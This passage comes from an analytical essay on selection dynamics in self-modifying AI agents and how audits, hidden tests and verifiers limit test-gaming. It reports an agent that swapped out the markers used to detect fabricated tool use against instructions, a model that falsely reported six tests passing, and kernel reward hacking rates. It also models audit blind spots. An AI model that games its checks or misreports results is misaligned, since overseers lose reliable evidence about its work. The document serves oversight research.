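Descendants keep most of their ancestors' code, so findings would accumulate even if the system chose parents at random. The 5.2 and 3.5 findings in the final best agents therefore don't show on their own that selection favoured tampering. False alarms accumulate in the same way, because a harmless line that the auditor wrongly flags can last as long as a tampered one.

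In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the average iteration added 1.18 findings. If selection ignored tampering and no findings disappeared, an agent three modifications away from the first would have roughly 3.5, the same as the average for the final best agents. An agent ten modifications away would have about 12. The best agent in the SWE-bench run had ancestors at iterations 4 and 56, so it was at least three modifications away from the first. Under the same assumptions, it would be expected to have at least 3.5 findings.

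So the Darwin Gödel Machine's figure of 3.5 shows no sign of enrichment, and it could even reflect selection against tampering if the best agents' lineages were long. Enrichment is still possible, because later rewrites may have removed some findings and the figure is an average over runs. For HyperAgents, 5.2 findings correspond to five or six average iterations. That would suggest enrichment if the best agents typically had only two or three modifications behind them, but the opposite if they had ten.

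The audit gives good evidence that these edits are heritable, because some of the earliest edits it found were still present in the final agents. The same auditor could also measure selection by comparing child agents that later became parents with siblings that never did.

### A gamer in the Darwin Gödel Machine

One case from the Darwin Gödel Machine fits the definition of a gamer much more clearly than an average audit finding. It comes from a separate experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tried to stop an agent from faking tool use. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when none had run.

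Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations and scored each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use, and a second point if it invented none and used tools in every call to the model. To detect invented tool use, the harness put special markers in the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call.

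Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had replaced the markers used to detect made-up tool use with another record format, despite instructions not to change them. The agent still made up tool use, but the check could no longer detect it. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without replacing the markers. Its lineage had improved the logs and tried several real remedies, such as deleting made-up results from the model's output.

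Agent 114 is a gamer because its high score came from a change to its code, which any child would inherit, and the agent lacked the property the test was meant to find. The change may have begun as an attempt to tidy the log, since a comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a structured format, but the definition doesn't require an intention to cheat.

This case shows that u is above zero in a real system, and that a gamer can outscore an agent that made honest progress. But Zhang and colleagues chose it as an example, so it isn't an estimate of how often gamers arise. They also report that such gaming was more common when the agent could see the checking code, but they give no rates. The case doesn't show that gaming spread, either. If the rule against parents with perfect scores applied here, agent 114 had no children and so didn't pass the trick on.

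### Less reward hacking in AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. Their system, AIDE², evolves research agents that improve code to raise a measurable score. In the 8-day run, an agent powered by Claude Opus 4.7 proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The candidate agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

As its main safeguard, AIDE² showed each candidate only a public score while it worked on a task, then graded its chosen solution on data the candidate had never seen. A rewritten candidate replaced the incumbent only if its average hidden grade was higher. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778 over the run.

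Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this lineage on kernel tasks, which had played no part in selection. As in the earlier KernelBench experiments, each agent saw only a kernel's speed in isolation, not its effect on training a whole model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that gain in the full training program or crashed there. There were 38 combinations of kernel and program, and each result used averages from three attempts.

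| Agent | Accepted rewrites | Cases of reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| Agent from step 47 | 5 | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Agent from step 85 | 7 | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | – | 15 of 38 | 39% |

The counts follow from the published percentages. Weco AI, the company that made AIDE², developed the human-designed agent over two years.

The fall from 21 cases to 12 is fairly large, but its size is uncertain because there were only 38 cases. If the cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 24 percentage points would run from about 2 to 45 points. Testing all the agents on the same 38 cases makes the comparison more precise than this interval suggests, but several cases may involve the same kernel in different programs, which would make it less precise. The last part of the trend, from 39% to 32%, is a difference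 of only three cases and could easily be due to chance.

The three agents also belong to one lineage, and the later two inherited most of their design from earlier versions, so they aren't separate tests of selection's usual effect. Srikanth and colleagues don't report hacking rates for their other two complete runs. They also ran six shorter loops that started from the step-47 agent. Measuring reward hacking in all the final agents would show whether the fall is typical.

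### Possible causes of the fall

Selection is one plausible explanation. A candidate that exploits the public score gains little if its solutions do badly on hidden data, so w should be lower than if the loop selected on the public score. Across the three complete runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score but not on the hidden one. A loop that selected only on public scores would have accepted at least some of them. These rewrites weren't necessarily gaming the tests, since luck and ordinary overfitting can also produce a high public score.

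Alternatively, a single edit may have caused most of the change. The final agent's standing instruction to prefer solutions that work on hidden data could also discourage kernels that are fast only in isolation. A prompt can have an effect of this size. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that asking agents to criticise their own work lowered hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 points in some cases, but didn't consistently help on ALE-Bench and sometimes made hacking worse there. Removing the hidden-data instruction from the final AIDE² agent and adding it to the starting agent would test this explanation directly.

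The search procedure also changed, from improving whichever solution had the highest public score to dividing effort among several strategies. All the agents had 20 steps on each kernel task, so the final agent may have spent fewer steps raising any one solution's public score. This may matter because, in the experiments that Zhao and colleagues reprinted, the gap between public and real success widened as the search went on. The final agent may also be better at finding real speedups. The human-designed agent reached 39% without any selection by AIDE², so better design may account for much of the fall.

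In the Price equation, these explanations differ in whether the change comes from selection or transmission. Suppose every rewrite, accepted or rejected, tended to lower the hacking rate by 3 points because Claude Opus 4.7 usually wrote more careful code than the starting agent had. Seven accepted rewrites would then lower the rate by 21 points, even if the hidden grades were unrelated to hacking. Selection would contribute only if the accepted rewrites lowered hacking more than the rejected ones did.

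AIDE² is well suited to this comparison because each proposal edits the current incumbent. After accepting the rewrite at step 6, it made 22 proposals from that same parent and accepted only the last. Testing all 22 on the kernel tasks, except any that didn't run, would give the sibling comparison needed to study enrichment. The run has seven such groups, each with one accepted rewrite, though the group that ended at step 2 has only one rejected sibling. Adding the six accepted rewrites from the other two complete runs would bring the total to 13, well short of the 50 in the earlier illustration.

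Noise in the grades weakens selection further. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, so some may have been accepted partly by luck. A rewrite accepted by luck could still affect hacking, but its acceptance would not show that the filter favoured less hacking.

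### Do the audit and AIDE² conflict?

The finding that tampering piles up is compatible with the finding that reward hacking falls. The audit counts suspicious edits in an agent's own code, while the kernel tests examine what an agent produces on new tasks, so one agent could get worse on the first measure and better on the second. For example, an auditor might well flag the final AIDE² agent's patch to a scoring script, even though the patch fixed a real fault.

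The systems also select on different information. AIDE² hides its grading data from the agents it evaluates, while the Darwin Gödel Machine shows the private tests to the model that proposes changes. Gaming could therefore become more common in one system and less common in the other. These results would conflict only if the same measure moved in opposite directions under similar tests, and nobody seems to have applied the audit to AIDE² or the kernel tests to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

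The audit is most informative about how often new gaming appears, but it doesn't measure u directly. Suppose the Darwin Gödel Machine really had 0.8 tampered edits per iteration. If one in twenty of them produced a variant that passed without the skill, u would be about 4%, and if none did, u would be zero. To narrow that range, researchers would have to undo each flagged edit and retest the agent to see whether its score had depended on the edit.

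The evidence on w is weaker and does not support a numerical estimate. The audit does not compare selected siblings with rejected ones, and the case of agent 114 provides only one comparison, between scores of 2.0 and 1.67. The AIDE² results are consistent with a w below 1 under hidden grading, but also with a w of exactly 1 and rewrites that happened to reduce hacking.

The audit provides more evidence about v. Findings that lasted from the first ten iterations to the end suggest that rewriting seldom removes tampering, though looking only at survivors can make an edit seem more durable than it is. An edit with a 5% chance of removal at each modification would still have a 60% chance of lasting through ten modifications. Reversion should be rarer than removal because it also requires the missing skill. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that contamination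 from a bad benchmark often survived when agents went on evolving on clean ones. Hacking became less common as the agent evolved in the AIDE² lineage, but the hacking rate measures a tendency across many tasks, so its fall doesn't give the chance that a gamer will have a genuine child.

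## How the design of tests changes the outcome

An engineer who finds gamers in an archive may want to add another check. Suppose an audit of each variant's code rejects a fraction k of the gamers and a fraction f of the genuine variants. It multiplies the pass ratio by

(1 − k) / (1 − f)

so it helps only if k is larger than f. An audit that rejected a random tenth of all variants would leave w unchanged and waste a tenth of the skilled agents.

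For example, suppose u = 1%, v = 0 and a coding test has w = 1.05. Without an audit, gamers take over, because w is above the threshold of 0.99. Now suppose an audit catches half of the gamers and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine variants. If every gamer has the same chance of being caught in every round, w falls to 1.05 × 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.55, and the gamer share, measured before the filter, settles at 2.2%. To prevent the takeover this way and keep the same number of genuine survivors, the loop has to produce only about 5% more variants.

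### Audits that miss the same gamers

The result is very different if the audit always catches one half of the new gamers and never catches the other half. For example, it might find every harness that opens an answer file but none that alters a log's format. The average catch rate for new gamers is still 50%, but the half the audit misses now has a w of 1.05 / 0.95, or about 1.11, and takes over.

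In a population that starts without gamers, this audit raises their share of variants after 40 generations to 78%, compared with 61% if there is no audit. The audit keeps rejecting genuine variants but never rejects the gamers that are spreading.

The next table adds two cases in between. Modification creates the two halves equally often.

| Catch rates for the two halves | w of the harder half to catch | Long-run gamer share |
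|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.55 | 2.2% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.88 | 5.1% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.995 | 100% |
| 100% and 0% | 1.11 | 100% |

To prevent a takeover here, the audit must catch every kind of gamer more than 10.4% of the time. An audit that caught each kind only 20% of the time would hold gamers at 8.6%, so covering every kind can matter more than having a high average catch rate.

When an engineer combines several tests, their pass ratios multiply only if the tests' errors are independent, meaning that a gamer that passes one test is no more likely than other gamers to pass the next. Two audits that each catch half of the gamers let 25% through if their errors are independent, but 50% if they miss the same ones. A comment on *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. Three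 that each caught 70% of gamers would let only 2.7% through. But if five audits all miss the same gamers and each rejects a different 5% of the remaining genuine variants, together they reject 23% of the genuine variants and raise those gamers' w from 1.05 to 1.36.

Engineers can check whether two audits share blind spots by testing them on models deliberately trained to game tests. *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes deliberately giving models known faults and counting how many an evaluation detects. If two audits each miss 30% of the planted test-gamers and their errors are independent, about 9% will escape both. If 25% escape both, the second audit adds little. This method only measures detection of the kinds of gaming that engineers thought to plant.

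### Hidden tests and changing tests

Hiding the scoring data, as AIDE² does, can lower both w and u, because answers are harder to find and the model that proposes rewrites can't tailor them to tests it hasn't seen. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) splits each dataset into three parts. The agent that writes modifications can see results on the first, scores on the second determine which agents become parents, and the researchers use the third only to measure agents after the search.

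A hidden test can still become less reliable, because heritable quirks that happen to suit its tasks can spread even if no agent has read the tasks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a gain can disappear on other data. In an experiment with an image classifier, one candidate raised accuracy by 0.43 percentage points on the images that had helped to select it. On 25,000 draws from a separate pool, it was 0.02 points less accurate than its parent, so the system rejected it.

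Changing the tests makes it harder for such quirks to spread. Suppose a trick has a w of 1.2 on one test and 0.5 on another. If the loop alternates between the tests, the odds of gaming fall by 40% every two rounds. If the engineer waits forty rounds before the first switch, a population that began with one gamer for every 99 genuine variants will be 94% gamers by then, and an archive of 20 may have only one genuine variant left. Eritrea's withdrawal of its HRP2 malaria tests was a switch of this kind. Alternating doesn't help against a trick that works on both tests, and it gives such tricks an advantage over narrower ones. Changing the tests also did not help on its own in Eicher's simulations.

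The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators as well as its agents. One evaluator, itself an evolving agent, stays fixed for a period called an epoch. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces it only if the challenger does better on a fixed, held-out set of human or objective judgements. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise, an agent that had gamed the old evaluator could keep its high score and continue producing new agents.

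For scientific papers, the system also collects AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted, and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. This lowers b but could also lower a, since some of those papers may have been good. The human accept-or-reject decisions in the fixed set limit any drop in a, because a reviewer that rejected everything would do badly on them. Iacob and colleagues report that the method produced reviewers that were equally strict with human and AI work. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the papers from writers that evolved with changing reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. That is encouraging, but the judges may share blind spots with the evolved reviewers.

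### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Another option is to require stronger evidence for each change. Wu and colleagues limit the chance that a run ever accepts a change that doesn't improve the score, for example to 5%. Test number k is then allowed an error chance of 5% / (k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however long the run. The limit holds only if each test uses valid new evidence and the agent can't alter the evaluator.

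In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, a loop that accepted any change that looked better on eight samples made at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of runs. The error budget reduced this to zero and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the ordinary 5% significance level did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations.

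The budget lowers c because fewer plain failures pass by luck. It doesn't protect against gamers, because a trick that reliably raises the score counts as an improvement. It could even raise w. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, the chance of accepting a modest real improvement falls from 28.7% at the 5% level to 4.6% at the level allowed for the tenth test. A trick that raises the score enough to pass at both levels would go from about 3.5 times as likely to pass as such an improvement to about 22 times as likely.

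*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a correction for edits that change the conditions under which the system judges them. Wu and colleagues note that no one has yet proved the combined system safe.

### How often to audit, and when to roll back

Reading every variant's code may be impractical. The next table shows what happens when the earlier audit that catches any gamer half the time is run less often. The coding test is the same, and u is still 1%.

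| Audit frequency | Long-run gamer share just before an audit |
|---|---|
| Every generation | 2.2% |
| Every 2nd generation | 4.9% |
| Every 5th | 16% |
| Every 10th | 72% |
| Every 11th | 100% |

Auditing every fifth generation wrongly rejects about a fifth as many genuine variants, but lets gamers become about seven times as common.

In a loop with a single incumbent, the engineer can return to an earlier version when an audit finds a gaming edit. Suppose 2% of accepted edits are gaming edits and the engineer wants a lineage of forty edits. After each batch of a fixed number of edits, a full audit checks the whole batch. If the batch contains any gaming, the audit has a 90% chance of finding it, and it never raises a false alarm. When the audit finds gaming, the engineer rolls back to the last version that passed and tries again.

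| Edits between audits | Chance that the final lineage contains gaming | Accepted edits needed, including discarded ones | Full audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1% | 44 | 9 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 48 | 5 |
| 20 | 9.3% | 57 | 3 |
| 40 | 11.1% | 80 | 2 |
| No audits | 55.4% | 40 | 0 |

A tighter limit on depth between audits lowers the final risk only slightly, because each new edit still goes through just one successful audit. The main benefit is that a rollback discards less honest work. Rolling back acts like a high v, but it also restores whatever skill the earlier version had, which a rewrite that only deletes a trick does not do.

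Saved ancestors also help an engineer find where gaming began once a better audit becomes available. If tricks never disappear after entering a lineage, the engineer can audit the version halfway along, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six audits are enough to find the first gaming edit among forty. The engineer can then try to reapply the later edits that didn't game the tests.

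Old versions also provide a fixed standard. If each version only has to be nearly as good as its parent, a permitted loss of half a point per step could add up to 20 points over forty steps. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical software that calls this problem "bio-creep". Comparing each candidate with an early ancestor as well as its parent would reveal the accumulated loss.

Small edits are easier to review, and they make it harder for a gaming change to get through alongside a useful one. But some real improvements need several changes at once. A planner may be useless until another part of the harness can carry out its plans. Even if every part helps by itself, five separate tests that each wrongly reject 5% of good edits would let all five parts through only about 77% of the time. Splitting up rewrites also doesn't prevent a trick from being introduced in pieces that each look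 harmless.

### Keeping an audit out of selection

Once an audit decides which variants survive, its results become a poor measure of gaming. For example, the audit that always catches one half of new gamers and never catches the other half flags about 5.5% of variants in the first generation after modification begins, most of which are genuine. By generation 40 it flags 1.2%, because the gamers it misses have replaced most of the genuine variants. An engineer who watched the number of flags would think the population was improving, even though the share of gamers had risen from 1% to 78%.

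In the earlier example from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, using a test only to reject finished models raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. If the test is easy to get around and developers train models to pass it, the share probably stays near 10%, because training can turn misalignment that the test detects into misalignment that it doesn't. A self-modifying loop only rejects finished variants, but the descendants of those that pass face the same test, so the loop's results can drift towards those of training models to pass it.

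A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a check can still be worthwhile. The training may bring the pass rates of aligned and misaligned models closer together, but it may also raise the odds that a model is aligned before the test. In the example, the odds of alignment started at 1 to 9 and aligned models passed nine times as often as misaligned ones, so a model that passed had even odds of being aligned. If training on the check raised the starting odds to 1 to 2 and lowered the ratio of pass rates to 3, the final odds would improve to 3 to 2.

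For self-modifying agents, u affects the starting odds. The reply recommends using good checks on throwaway runs to learn which training methods work. An engineer could similarly test several instructions for the model that rewrites agents and keep the one that produces the fewest gamers. This would lower u without rejecting any genuine variants in the real run, but repeatedly tuning against one audit would eventually weaken it too.

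It therefore makes sense to keep at least one audit outside selection. Suppose it catches half of all gamers, wrongly flags 5% of genuine variants, and flags 14 out of 100 variants. Leaving plain failures aside, the estimated gamer share is

(0.14 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 20%

with a standard error of about 8 points. This assumes that the audit still catches half of the gamers that remain. If it has the same blind spots as the audits used for selection, its catch rate will have fallen and the true share will be higher. Benchmarks outside selection, such as the four that Srikanth and colleagues used, can show that an improvement carries over to other tasks, but not that an agent is free of tricks that work everywhere.

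### Proofs that a computer can check

Gaming a test is much harder when passing it is nearly the same as having the intended property. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker verifies every step. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and procedures for writing Lean proofs. The agents can't change the code that checks proofs and keeps score. That code ignores an agent's own report of success, checks the proof against the original statement, and rejects "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It also runs the agent's code in separate processes and blocks or reverses changes to protected files.

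An agent that only pretended to prove theorems would have a b close to zero. The share of such gamers would stay at about u, because modification would keep creating them but almost none would survive.

The system also changes its benchmark of 76 tasks. After a generation in which the best agent solves more than 30%, the system replaces up to six of the tasks that every agent solved. Some of the new tasks are harder. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 held-out problems, up from 12.7% for the first agent. The best agent from a run with a fixed benchmark solved 32.0%. Li and colleagues did only one run of each kind. They also tested nine agents from the run with the changing benchmark but only two from the run with the fixed one, which gave the changing benchmark more chances to produce a high result.

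Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Li and colleagues limit the risk of such mismatches by using a fixed pool of problems. They hope that agents will eventually propose their own problems, though a lineage could then earn credit for statements that look difficult but are trivial to prove.

The score also rewards only the finished proof. Li and colleagues recorded how agents broke proofs into smaller parts but gave no credit for it. Several lineages tried to prove the parts first and then assemble them, but the parts often didn't fit together. Agents that wrote a whole proof and repaired it using Lean's error messages usually won. One agent's records contained 173 verified parts and 958 that were only labels. If people wanted well-structured proofs as well as correct ones, this filter would reject many of the variants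 moving toward that goal.

Some lineages also came to rely on native_decide, a Lean command that proves a statement by compiling a program and running it. Such a proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its small core checker, so a compiler bug could cause Lean to accept a false statement. Li and colleagues report no such case, but selection would favour an agent that found such a bug. Banning the command would remove this risk, but it would also rule out some correct proofs.

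### Laboratories that cut corners

Most work has no equivalent of Lean's checker. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled what happens in scientific research when laboratories pass on their methods and the number of publications determines which ones spread. Each of 100 labs has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. With the chance of detecting a true effect fixed at 80%,

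chance of starting a study in each time step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

false-positive rate = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e)

All labs begin with an effort of 75, so they start a study in 62.5% of time steps and have a false-positive rate of 5%. A lab with an effort of 1 starts a study in every step and gets a positive result for two thirds of false hypotheses. A tenth of hypotheses are true, and journals publish every new positive result but no new negative ones. At these rates, a lab with an effort of 1 publishes 8.7 times as many papers as a lab with an effort of 75, and 88% of its papers are wrong, compared with 36%.

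At each step an old lab closes, and the most successful of ten labs drawn at random founds a new one. The new lab inherits the founding lab's level of effort, occasionally with a small change. No lab tries to deceive anyone or adjusts its own methods, but average effort still falls towards the minimum.

Smaldino and McElreath then had labs repeat published studies. If a result failed to replicate, the original lab lost 100 times what the paper had earned. Effort fell more slowly, but it still reached the minimum even when half of all studies were replications. A simpler version of the model showed why. Replication could make careful labs more successful on average, but some careless labs escaped detection, and these had the highest totals. New labs came from the most successful existing labs, so the highest totals mattered more than the average. An archive that draws most of its parents from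 the highest scorers has the same weakness, because an audit can remove most test-gaming agents and still leave a few at the top.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the original model's main conclusion with an independent version of the model, and found a coding error in the original. With the error corrected and labs free to evolve how often they replicated, nearly all studies became replications for a while. Many were careless, because journals accepted every replication. Agents that audit other agents could become careless in the same way if they earned credit for how many audits they did instead of how accurate the audits were.

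Auditing a lab's whole record worked better in the simulations in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018). Without audits, quality collapsed in all but 0.2% of simulations. With 1.94% of papers audited, 95% of simulations avoided a collapse. The benefit came mainly from the assumption that audited labs, their founders and their offshoots would all become more careful. The table shows the results of auditing 1.35% of papers.

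| Response to an audit | Simulations that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| Worst third of labs close, and the others don't change | 0.4% |
| Worst third close, and related labs raise effort by 5 | 71.4% |
| No labs close, but related labs raise effort by 5 | 90.0% |
| Worst third close, and related labs raise effort by 10 | 9.3% |
| Worst third close, and related labs raise effort by 1 | 100% |

An upcoming audit doesn't make a harness more careful. The closest equivalent is for the engineer to remove a trick from a variant and all its relatives, but that doesn't give them the skill they lack. Repairs can also put honest variants at a disadvantage. Simulated labs that raised their effort by 10 published so much less that careless rivals displaced them, and a repaired agent with a lower score could lose to unrepaired ones in the same way. Timing matters too, since every simulation that began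 with an effort of 50 or less collapsed. Engineers have a large advantage over research funders because they can audit every variant and rerun it under controlled conditions.

Checking work more carefully may not improve the population of labs or agents that produces it. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, found that very effective, though imperfect, peer review reduced errors in published papers but hardly changed the labs' methods. Similarly, reviewing an agent's patches before anyone uses them protects users but doesn't stop the archive from selecting agents that game the tests.

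A lottery that gave research funds only to labs below a maximum false-positive rate worked better in the 2019 model. Even a loose limit of 30% often cut false findings by about 60%, while a lottery open to every lab did no better in the long run than funding the labs that published most. An archive could choose parents in a similar way, drawing at random from all the variants that pass an audit and reach a modest score. A variant that gamed the test to score 97% would then have no more children on average than a genuine variant that scored 60%. But a genuine variant that scored 97% would have no advantage either, so real skill would improve more slowly.
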